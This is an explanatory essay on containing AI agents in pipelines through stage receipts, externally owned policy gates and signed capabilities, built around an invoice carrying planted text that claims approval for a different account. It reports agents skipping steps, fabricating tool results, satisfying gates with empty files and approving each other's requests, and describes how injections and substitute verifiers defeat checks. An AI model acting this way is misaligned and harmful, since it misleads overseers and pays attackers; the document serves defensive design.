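# Containing AI agents inside orchestrated pipelines: required stage results, externally owned policy gates and signed capability scopes

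## Why an agent's authority is placed outside its reasoning

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, which are ordinary software functions such as a database query, an email client or a bank's payment interface. The model takes in some text, picks a tool and its arguments, receives the result and picks again. Because the model makes these choices while the program runs, the same agent may follow a different path each time it does the same task. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) regard this variability as part of what makes agents useful, and also as the reason nobody can verify an agent's behaviour in advance.

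A company can place an agent inside a pipeline, which is made up of stages with defined inputs and outputs. Either an agent or ordinary code carries out each stage. The orchestrator is the program that runs the pipeline. It starts each stage, keeps the true record of progress and determines what happens next. The executor performs actions in the outside world, such as sending money. In pipeline containment, the orchestrator and its trusted components, rather than the agent, determine what the agent may do. This relies on stages that cannot run without the previous stage's result, policy gates that the agent does not own, and signed capability scopes that the agent cannot change.

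### An invoice with planted text

Suppose a company pays its suppliers in four stages: read the invoice, match it to a purchase order, approve it, and pay it. An agent reads and matches the invoice and drafts the payment. Only the executor holds the bank credentials. An invoice for €4,800 arrives from supplier 17, but someone has tampered with the file, adding a note in small grey type under the line items that the invoice is already approved and payable to a different account.

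The company's instructions and the contents of the invoice reach the model as one stretch of text, the prompt. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and this process doesn't separate instructions from material to work on. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The name is based on SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs the contents of a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command beforehand so that the database can never treat the input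 as part of it. Prompts have no equivalent, and David C thinks they may never have one.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. The attackers could see the preceding conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, so the organisers treat these rates as an upper bound on what a single-turn attack achieves, not as a real-world frequency. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 independent attempts, which would cost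 very little if each meant sending an invoice.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computer tasks and found no consistent link between capability and resistance to injections. GPT-5 acted on 26.3% of the injections, about three times the rate of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the user's task.

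### Proposal, admission and effect

Several things must happen between a sentence in an invoice and money leaving the bank, and Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, separate them into three events:

- Proposal: the model emits a candidate action, say a transfer of €4,800 to the account in the planted text.
- Admission: a security check authorises one exactly specified action.
- Effect: the executor commits a change in the outside world, and the money moves.

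A compromised model can make a forbidden proposal that the check refuses. A faulty component can also alter a harmless proposal on its way to the bank.

Many agents have no separate step for authorising actions. *AgentCap* (2026) describes tool-using agents as collapsing the distinction between proposing an action and authorising it. Any call the model emits runs with whatever credentials the program holds, so there is no check to stop a call that results from an injected instruction.

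Containment controls admission and effect, but does not try to guarantee that the proposal itself is sound. Zheng and Yang assume a compromised planner in every attack they run. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such checks, is likewise designed to block calls that break the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The assumption is pessimistic, but it simplifies the check. A hostile agent, a deceived agent and an agent that has misread a digit all produce a proposed payment, and the check does not need to distinguish between them.

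Invoice text cannot be kept out of the payment altogether, because the amount and the invoice number come from it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) states that information arriving during the task may fill in the details of an action the user has already authorised, but may not create authority the user never gave. The agent can therefore take the figure of €4,800 from the invoice, but cannot treat anything in the invoice as approval to pay.

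### Why a rule in the prompt does not enforce anything

Telling the agent to pay only accounts in the supplier register and to ignore instructions inside invoices would be much simpler. Kaptein and colleagues accept that such a rule makes a violation less likely, but they object that nothing prevents the action if the model produces it anyway. The model also receives the rule in the same way as the planted sentence, as text to process.

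Prompt rules help, sometimes a lot. Nguyen and colleagues tested explicit warnings against injection on a subset of tasks and attacks chosen because agents were most vulnerable there. The warnings cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, the lowest of any defence in their main comparison, but about one attack in seven still worked.

*AIRGuard* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing a policy both as prompt text and as a check on each tool call before it ran. The prompt version lowered attack success from 22% to 17%. The runtime check lowered it to 4%, though useful task completion fell from 86% to 75%. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Agents made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restrained them, and 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt also listed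 the permitted tools for each case. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list the agent received, the rate was zero. This result did not depend on the agent's obedience, because the agent had no connection to those tools.

The two approaches also need different justifications. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a guardrail is justified by the claim that the model is unlikely to obey the attacker, which has to hold up against persistent attackers and a compromised model. An outside monitor is justified by the claim that the set of permitted actions is bounded whatever the model does. Engineers then have to check whether the policy and the code are right, and they can be wrong about either. *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy.

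An external policy gate adds little if the model writes the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that when a system derives an agent's permissions from a plain-language task description, a manipulated prompt could expand the agent's authority through the authorisation process itself. Plain language is also too imprecise to define permissions. "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. Someone also has to turn an instruction like "Pay our suppliers" into named accounts, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and a statement of who must approve what.

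### Older ideas behind the design

Computer security faced a similar problem with human users half a century ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The study's panel had to assume that a malicious user already had legitimate access and could run his own programs, so keeping intruders out was no longer enough. It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism.

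- It must always be invoked. Security engineers now call this complete mediation: every route to an effect passes through the check. An old script with a stored bank password would break it in the invoice pipeline.
- It must be tamper-proof. If the agent can edit the list of permitted accounts, the list protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

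Anderson showed how a real system failed. The hardware of the HIS 635 computer confined each program to its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output. Most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended, so the hardware check was not always invoked. GCOS III could not serve as the reference monitor itself because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to analyse. A language model makes a poor reference monitor for the same reason, however well it scores in tests.

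Tamper-proofing is also hard to achieve for agents. Many agent frameworks include guardrails that run inside the agent's own process, and Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent that can write code could in principle use it to bypass them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) makes a similar criticism of several research defences, which enforce their policies in the same process, or at least the same zone of trust, that the attacker influences through the model.

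A security claim's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the claim to hold. In the invoice pipeline, these are the orchestrator, the check, the executor, the supplier register and the cryptographic keys. Zheng and Yang include the current policy and the record of permits already used in their base, but leave out the model. The claim should still hold if something outside the base fails. Under Anderson's rule for exceptions, any program the check does not cover is part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.

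A different kind of failure can occur even when every component follows its rules. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler had authority from both its own licence and the user's request, but no way to indicate which it was using. The term "confused deputy" has since been used for a component that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority.

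Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler if it has the company's power to pay and follows instructions from whoever wrote the invoice. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because, in his view, programmers cannot repair them the way they could repair the compiler. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Supplier 17 may ask for money but cannot order the bank to send it, so an agent reading the supplier's invoice should not be able to do so either.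 The rule is a version of least privilege, the principle that every program should hold only the permissions its job requires. An agent in the reading stage needs to open one file and return a few fields. If planted text takes over the agent at that stage, the attacker can get a wrong entry into a form, which a later stage still has to catch.

### The box and what it costs

Marc Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026) for a deterministic layer of control outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. A deterministic layer always gives the same answer to the same request under the same conditions. He writes that people build agents because conventional workflows, though cheap and predictable, stall at the first unexpected case. Constraining what an agent can think is hard to do with strong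 guarantees, and it reduces the flexibility that justified building the agent. Limits on its actions can be exact without restricting its reasoning.

Brooker's example is customer refunds. If the box ensures that no refund exceeds the purchase price and that each order gets only one, a company can calculate the most it could lose in refunds without knowing anything about the latest prompt injection. His sample policy is weaker. It lets a refund agent issue refunds below 500, with no condition on the purchase price or the number of refunds, so on its own it would allow repeated refunds of 499. Brooker is describing his employer's product, though the general argument does not depend on it. He grants that careful prompting raises success rates and lowers costs, and that most existing authorisation systems cannot express all the limits one would want.

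Placing authority outside the agent's reasoning also takes away some flexibility when the agent acts. A rule that permits payments only to registered accounts will also block a payment to a supplier who really has changed banks, however good the agent's explanation, until someone with the authority to update the register does so. The drop of 11 percentage points in useful task completion in *AIRGuard* gives some idea of how much useful work such refusals can prevent, although the figure would differ for another policy on other tasks.

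Containment in this sense differs from sandboxing, which isolates a running process and restricts the files, memory and network connections it can reach. Brooker uses both. His agents run in an isolated environment that blocks all network traffic except to a gateway, and the gateway applies the policy. The design needs the isolation because without it the agents could bypass the gateway. But isolation can't separate a good payment from a bad one when both use the same permitted connection and differ only in the account number. A sandbox could keep the invoice agent out of the payroll files on the same server, but it would not stop the €4,800 from going to the wrong account. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, every agent ran in an isolated container with restricted network access, and the injections still compromised the agent's behaviour in 19.6% of attacks on average.

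## Stages that cannot run without the previous stage's result

The company in the invoice example wants its pipeline to match every invoice to a purchase order before paying it. It can enforce this by writing the payment stage as a function that takes the match result as a required argument. A call that leaves out a required argument normally fails before any of the function's code runs, so the payment stage cannot start without a match result, even if the agent decides that it should.

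In symbols, stage $k$ of the pipeline is a function

$$y_k = f_k(x_k, r_{k-1})$$

where $x_k$ is the stage's input, $y_k$ is its output and $r_{k-1}$ is evidence that the previous stage ran. The orchestrator starts the stage only if it accepts $r_{k-1}$. How much protection this gives depends on who can produce that evidence.

### From an instruction to a required reference

The simplest way to set the order of stages is to state it in the prompt, for example by telling the agent to match an invoice before paying it. Agents often fail to follow such procedures. *AgentLens* (2026) summarises 32 reviews of how well coding agents followed instructions. At least 15 reported that the agent skipped or merged steps, made edits before approval, or failed to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. In one case, the agent jumped from step 2 to step 8.

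An agent can skip a step and still produce a correct final result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline-service agent that earned full marks on a benchmark because the final database was correct, although the agent had never checked that its changes had gone through.

Developers can instead fix the order in the program, as a graph whose nodes are stages and whose edges are the permitted transitions. LangGraph is one library that supports this. The payment node then runs only after the matching node, and the agent cannot change that order. But an edge guarantees only that control passed from one node to the next. In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) object that such frameworks rely on the agent's own report that it finished a node's work. If the matching agent returns "done" without opening the purchase order, the payment node still runs.

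If the match result is a required argument of the payment tool, the framework rejects any call that omits it, but the agent fills in the argument and can invent a result. Suppose the planted note leads the agent to skip matching. The agent can still write that the invoice matches purchase order PO-3312 for €4,800. The format is right, the amount is right because it comes from the invoice, and the order number may even exist, so the framework would accept the call.

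Agents invent results like this without any attacker. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents multi-step tasks with real files and databases and made one of the tools fail. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of these runs ended with a specific wrong answer stated as fact. The rate was highest, at 38%, when the tool returned partial data. In one example, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum of 32,000 as the total revenue instead of the correct 48,750. None of the four was a leading model, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents. Still, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so agents that were better at recovering from faults did not reliably fabricate less.

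An invented result can also become the input to later work. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent described a flight reservation page that it had not captured. It then created two real calendar events with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed".

Some defences try to trace where an argument came from. The controller in *ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user, a named tool or the model itself, and a second model uses the labels to judge the call. The method in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) looks for each argument's value in the user's input and recorded tool outputs, and gives the argument low trust if it carries authority and its origin is ambiguous. Either approach could expose an order number that the agent made up. A real order number from an earlier search is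 harder to catch, because the label would correctly show that a tool had returned PO-3312 but not whether anyone had compared that order with this invoice.

The remaining option is for the orchestrator to look up the match result in its own records instead of accepting it from the agent. The payment call then contains at most a reference, such as a record number. If the matching stage never ran, there is no record, and the agent cannot create one through the call. The planted note fails too, because the payment stage doesn't take approval from the text of the invoice. The agent can still make up a reference or supply one that belongs to another invoice, so the orchestrator has to check that the record exists and matches the invoice being paid.

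### Checking a stage receipt

The orchestrator looks up a stage receipt, which is a trusted component's record that a given stage ran on given inputs and produced a given output. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a version for single tool calls. The runtime executes each call and writes exactly one receipt, with the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change. The runtime signs the receipt with a key that the model never receives.

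Basu's system uses receipts to check an agent's statements after the agent has done the work. On a test set of 1,800 constructed scenarios, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that had never happened. A pipeline can be stricter and require a receipt before the next stage starts. It then doesn't have to find false claims in the agent's prose, because a claim without a receipt can't start the next stage.

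For a stage with one predecessor, the check could look like this:

```
start_stage(stage, task, input, reference):
    r = records.find(reference)

    if r does not exist:                          refuse
    if r.stage != stage.previous:                 refuse
    if r.issuer not in allowed_issuers[r.stage]:  refuse
    if r.task != task.id:                         refuse
    if r.output_digest != digest(input):          refuse
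    if now - r.time > stage.max_age:              refuse
    if r.used:                                    refuse

    mark r as used and start the stage    # one indivisible operation
```

Because of the stage and issuer conditions, a receipt for reading the invoice cannot be used as a receipt for matching it. Supplier 17 has probably sent earlier invoices that have their own genuine match receipts, and the task condition prevents those receipts from being used for this invoice. Basu's receipt has no task field, but the verification engine's ledger for the current session serves a similar purpose. The digest condition ties the receipt to the exact data that the next stage will use, so a match for €4,800 cannot support a payment of €48,000.

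The age limit and the "used" mark prevent replay, the reuse of a genuine approval on an occasion it was not issued for. The last line must run as one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies of the payment stage started at the same moment could both find the receipt unused and pay.

How the orchestrator refuses also affects what the agent does next. In an experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents that received a plain "permission denied" error reported failure or gave no result in 78% of runs. They fabricated results in 15% of runs, compared with 38% when they received partial data. An explicit refusal therefore seems safer than an empty or partial match result, which the agent might try to complete.

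### Bookkeeping and software supply chains

Businesses relied on this kind of control long before they had agents. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on commercial computer security. They thought earlier research had concentrated on keeping data secret, as the defence establishment needed, and neglected integrity, the protection of data from improper changes. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, summarises their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

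A well-formed transaction changes data only through a procedure that keeps them consistent. For instance, a clerk can change an account balance by posting an entry that debits one account and credits another, but cannot edit the balance directly. Separation of duty divides a transaction into steps for different people. Clark and Wilson used purchasing as an example: one person authorises the order, others record the arrival of the goods and the invoice, and nobody should authorise payment until the earlier steps are properly complete. An employee who could do every step alone could order from a fictitious company and pay it.

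The payment stage that requires a match receipt is a well-formed transaction in this sense. The orchestrator can also use the issuer field to enforce separation of duty, by refusing an approval issued by whoever did the matching. This rule is dynamic because what someone may do depends on what they have already done in the same transaction. Nash and Poland gave a commercial example of such a policy that mechanisms based on the US government's security criteria could not implement alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It enforced a sensible policy with separation of duty but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules, so those rules are not the only workable version of the idea.

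When agents perform the duties, separation of duty can easily exist in name only. If two agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, text planted in the invoice that deceives the matching agent may well deceive the approving agent too. The receipts would show two issuers, but the company would have little of the protection that two independent employees provide.

The system in *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) applies similar ideas to the steps between writing a program and installing it. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the required steps, who may carry them out, and which files each step may use and produce. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing digests of its input and output files. Before installing the program, the user's computer checks that the layout is genuine and has not expired, that every step has enough valid records, and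 that the files entering each step are exactly those that left the earlier one. Verification fails if a step was skipped, because its record is missing, or if a file comes from a previous run, because its digest differs.

Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 past supply-chain compromises and concluded that their three deployments could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. The check happens at the end of the chain, which is early enough for software that does nothing until someone installs it. A payment pipeline has to check before the money is sent, because complete records are of little use if the verifier finds the missing match afterwards.

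### How StateGate decides that a stage is complete

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to agents that receive long written procedures and carry out only part of them. They distinguish skipped invocations, in which the agent doesn't perform a required action, from fabricated results, in which it claims without evidence to have performed one. Their system, StateGate, therefore keeps two records of progress. The agent writes the claimed state, but only the orchestrator can write the authoritative state, which determines what happens next.

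A separate program, the validator, decides whether a stage is complete. It checks artifacts, the files the stage should have left on disk, and does not rely on the agent's report. If the artifacts pass, the orchestrator advances the authoritative state and saves it. If something is missing, the orchestrator adds a list of the missing items to the prompt and runs the stage again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it stops the whole run.

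The orchestrator also starts a separate agent run for each stage, with only that stage's instructions and tools. In the invoice pipeline, the matching agent would have no payment tool, so it could not pay early even if it believed the planted note. Huang and colleagues treat this as a hard requirement. They consider the defence against skipped steps lost if the only way to restrict a tool on the underlying platform is to instruct the agent not to use it.

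Each rule that the system enforces takes one of four forms:

- A state-field assertion reads a value from a file, for example to confirm that the match record names a purchase order.
- A state-machine membership assertion tests whether the current state is one of those permitted. Approval might require the state "matched".
- A coverage-count assertion counts artifacts. An invoice with three line items might need three comparisons.
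- A capability-whitelist assertion looks through the tool log or the authorisation records for calls that the stage was not allowed to make.

Many rules in a written procedure do not fit any of these forms. Before moving a rule out of the prompt, the designer asks whether a program can decide if the agent has met the rule, whether meeting it leaves lasting evidence, whether the rule matters across a boundary between stages, and whether the check would preserve the rule's whole meaning once its sentence is removed from the prompt. If any answer is no, the rule stays in the prompt. "The invoice total must equal the order total" could pass all four tests. A program cannot decide whether the agent has met "Query anything that looks unusual", so the company would still depend on the agent to follow that rule.

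### What a compliance rate of one means

Huang and colleagues claim to prove that compliance with these external rules is "identically one", while compliance with rules in a prompt decays as the context gets longer. Their formula for the external rules is

$$\varphi = (1-\delta)^m$$

where $m$ is the number of required transitions between stages and $\delta$ is the probability that the runtime misjudges one of them. The result is one only if $\delta$ is zero. With an error rate of 1% and 20 transitions, it would be about 82%. The length of the context does not appear in the formula, and this is a real advantage over a rule in the prompt, but the rate still falls as the number of transitions grows.

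The formula also leaves out the agent's failures. Huang and colleagues define compliance as the probability that a run completes every required transition, but a run can fail to do so because their orchestrator stops it when the agent uses up its retries. If the checks work, it is still true that any run that reaches the end has passed all of them. This narrower claim is the important one for containment, because a stuck invoice causes a delay, whereas an unmatched payment could cost the company €4,800.

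Even a perfect validator checks only the condition in its code. The agent's own run produces the artifacts it reads, and Huang and colleagues argue only that faking them would take too much time to be worthwhile. But some fakes are quick to make. If a gate counts files, for example, an agent can satisfy it with empty ones.

Huang and colleagues compared StateGate with a single long prompt and two versions of a LangGraph workflow on one task. The agent had to find a hidden flaw that let users bypass a login check, which meant extracting the right program files, decompiling them into readable Java code and analysing them.

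| Set-up | Time | Files decompiled | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single long prompt | 34.7 min | 6 | 6 | No |
| LangGraph, no artifact checks | 55.1 min | 0 | 0 | No |
| LangGraph with stage gates | 79.8 min | 25,232 | 19 | No |
| StateGate | 66.5 min | 178 | 178 | Yes |

The gated LangGraph workflow shows that a check can pass without serving its purpose. The workflow produced a huge number of files, but the agent analysed fewer than one in a thousand of them, and the gates relied on the agent's own report of what it had done within each stage.

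StateGate's success is weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues report one set of figures for each set-up and give neither the model nor the number of runs, so the results cannot establish any rate, let alone 100%. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of checking artifacts from the effect of giving each stage its own prompt and tools. Measuring how much each part contributes would take repeated runs on other kinds of task.

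### Correct order and correct judgement

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose "compliance-by-construction", in which a formal model of the process determines which activities are possible at each point. The language model carries out an activity but never chooses the next state. If this works as intended, the pipeline's structure prevents wrong sequences, missing approvals and skipped mandatory steps, but not errors of judgement.

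Rombach and colleagues take their main example from drug manufacturing, where staff have to classify a production fault as minor, major or critical. Software can reject any answer outside these categories and require that a critical fault lead to a notice to the regulator, but it cannot check whether a fault that the model classified as minor was really critical. They see no general solution to this problem. The conditions that a program can verify tend to catch few errors, and the most useful ones, such as whether a corrective measure addresses the root cause, require judgement. Rombach and colleagues would leave those to additional monitoring and human review. Their paper is a position paper, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the approach is feasible in practice.

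The invoice pipeline has the same difficulty when a stage runs but checks nothing. Suppose the matching agent picks PO-3312 without comparing it with the invoice. The orchestrator still issues a genuine receipt because the stage ran on this invoice and produced this output, and every condition in the pseudocode holds. Torres-Arias and colleagues call the equivalent supply-chain attack a "fake-check". For example, someone with a valid key might forge the results of a test suite. Their system can require several parties to perform the step and report the same result, which helps to the extent that the parties are independent.

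A stage can also do nothing because of an ordinary software fault. *RECEIPT* (2026) found that seven of eight widely used agent harnesses, the programs that run commands on an agent's behalf, close a command's input channel when no terminal is attached. In its tests, closed input caused 11.5% of commands to return status 0, the conventional code for success, without performing the requested action. A pipeline that issued a receipt for every status 0 would certify all of these commands as successful.

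Designers can reduce the problem by having ordinary code do any part of the work that has an exact answer. The agent could suggest PO-3312, and code would then fetch the order from the purchasing database, compare the supplier and the total, and write both totals into the receipt. The agent would influence only which order the code tries. It could still choose wrongly if supplier 17 had two open orders for €4,800.

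Kaynar and colleagues found some benefit from checks of this kind. They added a monitor that used code to compare the agent's final answer with the tool outputs, and a stronger model to correct the agent along the way. Correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, but it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, so its vetoes were close to useless. But a code check doesn't help if it uses the same bad data as the agent. Adding up the truncated sales table again would still give 32,000, so the matching code should fetch the purchase order itself instead of accepting the agent's copy.

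The checks need testing too. To find gates that always pass, StateGate damages sample artifacts and confirms that the corresponding gate reports an error. For the invoice pipeline, engineers could submit an invoice with the wrong total and check that no match receipt appears.

### Stale results, retries and optional branches

A correct match can become wrong before the payment runs. If the purchasing department cancels PO-3312 at noon, a match made at nine is out of date, but the digest check still passes because the invoice has not changed. An age limit shortens the time in which this can happen, though any particular limit is somewhat arbitrary. A more precise check records the purchase order's version in the receipt and compares it with the current version just before payment. StateGate does not recheck stages that have already passed when it resumes an interrupted run. This is reasonable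 for a scan of program files that don't change, but a payment pipeline that resumed on Monday could pay based on Friday's match.

When a stage runs more than once, the agent may be able to choose between its results. If an approver sends an invoice back and the agent matches it again, the orchestrator has two match receipts and should cancel the first so that the agent cannot pick the more favourable one. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes QuantHarness, a system for developing trading strategies. QuantHarness keeps outputs that later fail a check, which leaves them available for an audit, but its runtime makes outputs available to later stages only on approval. A legitimate loop, however, needs more than one valid receipt. An order that arrives in three deliveries may require three matches, each with its own number so that the agent cannot present the first delivery three times.

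Retries also give the agent information. StateGate's list of missing items helps an honest agent finish the job, but a compromised agent can use it to learn exactly what to forge. A low retry limit and less detailed error messages would reduce this risk but stop more honest runs.

Payment is the hardest stage to retry. Suppose the executor sends the transfer and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the orchestrator leaves the receipt marked as used, supplier 17 may never receive the money, but if it clears the mark, the company may pay twice. *HINTBench* (2026) lists both repeating a completed action and reporting success after a timeout among the faults that make an agent's run unsafe, so the orchestrator can't rely on the agent's account of what happened. The orchestrator can give the payment an identifier in advance, record the payment as pending, and ask the bank about that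 identifier before retrying. This works only if the bank supports such queries or rejects duplicates.

Optional branches make it harder to decide which receipts a stage should require. Suppose the company lets invoices below €500 skip approval. The payment stage can no longer require an approval receipt in every case, but treating a missing receipt as a sign that approval was unnecessary would be dangerous, because any fault that lost the receipt would also remove the requirement. The orchestrator should apply the €500 rule itself, to the amount the bank will actually transfer, and issue a receipt for the exemption. The payment stage can then require either an approval receipt or an exemption receipt.

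The exemption is only as reliable as the data behind it. If utility bills need no purchase order and the agent decides what counts as a utility bill, an attacker only has to influence that label. A dishonest supplier could also split a €4,800 bill into ten €480 invoices without influencing the agent at all. Each invoice would legitimately qualify for an exemption, so checking them one at a time would let all ten through.

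## Policy gates that the agent does not own

A match receipt shows that the matching stage ran on an invoice, but not that the company allows the payment the agent proposes next. The invoice pipeline therefore needs a gate that checks the proposed payment before it reaches the executor and permits it, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. Suppose the gate's policy allows payments only to the account listed for each supplier in the supplier register.

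The agent can defeat this gate without breaking into it. Control of any one of these is enough:

- The text of the policy. An agent that can edit the policy can add the account from the planted note to the permitted ones.
- The choice of policy. If the treasury department has a looser policy, the invoice agent can claim to be the treasury's agent.
- The evaluation. If the agent decides whether a payment complies, the planted note can persuade it that this one does.
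- The facts. If the agent tells the gate which account is registered, it can name the attacker's account.

In the last case the company has the right rule and evaluates it correctly, and the money still goes to the attacker.

### Who writes the policy and who selects it

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), people write the policies. A policy engineer drafts each policy, two other office-holders sign it, and a policy authority seals it with a key in a repository that agents cannot write to. To change a rule, a compromised agent would need the identities of two people. *aiAuthZ* puts the policy store and the users' keys in a separate trust domain, for which the agent has no credentials.

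A language model can still help draft the policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes formal policies from the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the company's policy documents. A critic returns each draft until it meets a set standard, and ordinary code generates a schema from the tool definitions to check the result. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) also used a model for first drafts, but people then reviewed, corrected and froze the rules. Their policies for three customer-service domains contain 45 rules that cover 43 tools and take up 583 lines of code.

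This drafting happens before any invoice arrives, so the planted note cannot influence it. Checking the rules against a schema can expose a rule about a tool that does not exist, but it won't catch a payment limit that is ten times too high, so someone who knows what the company intends has to read the rules.

A well-written policy offers no protection if the agent can have a different one applied. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) ties each checking component to a single contract, which states what an operation requires and what it must produce. The component receives the contract from outside, computes the contract's digest and compares it with the expected digest. If an attacker substitutes a looser contract, the digests differ and the system alerts a person.

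### Who evaluates the policy and who supplies the facts

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, had three models evaluate a policy themselves. The prompt required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and the models ruled on 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted all of them. Even with the models set to give their most predictable output, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. A gate therefore has to be deterministic code that runs outside the agent's process.

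The gate also needs facts that the agent cannot invent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* warns that an agent that falsifies the context it sends will get a "deterministic and false verdict". It proposes that other components attest the deciding facts, or that the gate collect them itself. The gate built by Sankar and colleagues collects them by reading the live database before each call, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved has no effect. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) likewise fixes a tool's destination when an administrator registers the tool, and ignores claims of authority in the arguments the model writes.

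The rule that an invoice may supply details but not authority also applies to sources the company trusts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a grant that already covers the partner contact, whom a trusted directory identifies as Alice. The directory cannot extend the grant to anyone else. Similarly, the supplier register can supply the account but cannot approve the payment.

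### A proposer may not verify its own decision

ElBendary's architecture does not let an agent be both an actor, which carries out operations, and a verifier, which checks them. Work follows a sequence called Propose-Verify-Act-Verify. For the €4,800 payment, the agent proposes a transfer and a verifier checks it against the contract. If the proposal passes, the executor pays, and a verifier then compares the bank's confirmation with the proposal. Structural checks, such as whether the contract is the right one, must run as ordinary code without a language model.

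The rule also covers the orchestrator, which in ElBendary's architecture may be an agent. He argues that a compromised orchestrator cannot verify its own actions or suppress a verifier's result. If it skips a check, later components can detect the gap in the log, provided that the orchestrator cannot alter the log. He is less convincing when he argues that a replacement verifier tied to the same contract, with the same digest check, would perform the same verification. An attacker could write a replacement that checks the digest correctly and then reports every payment as compliant. ElBendary supports his claims with reasoned arguments, without formal proofs or experiments.

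Agents can also get around the split by approving each other's requests. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can do so "by routing through each other". For instance, the invoice agent could start a second agent and have it approve the payment. The approver's authority has to come from the company, and the proposing agent must not be able to choose or instruct the approver.

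### How a call passes through Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a gate that resolves all four ownership questions. OBPE is a proxy between the agent and its tools. It holds the credential for the tools, so the agent cannot call them directly. Its designers work for the software vendor Redpanda Data, which has a production version, and they released a simplified prototype for testing.

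When the agent makes a call, the platform attaches the agent's identity separately from the arguments the agent writes. The proxy uses this identity to select the agent's policy. If the identity were an argument, the agent could leave it out and escape its restrictions.

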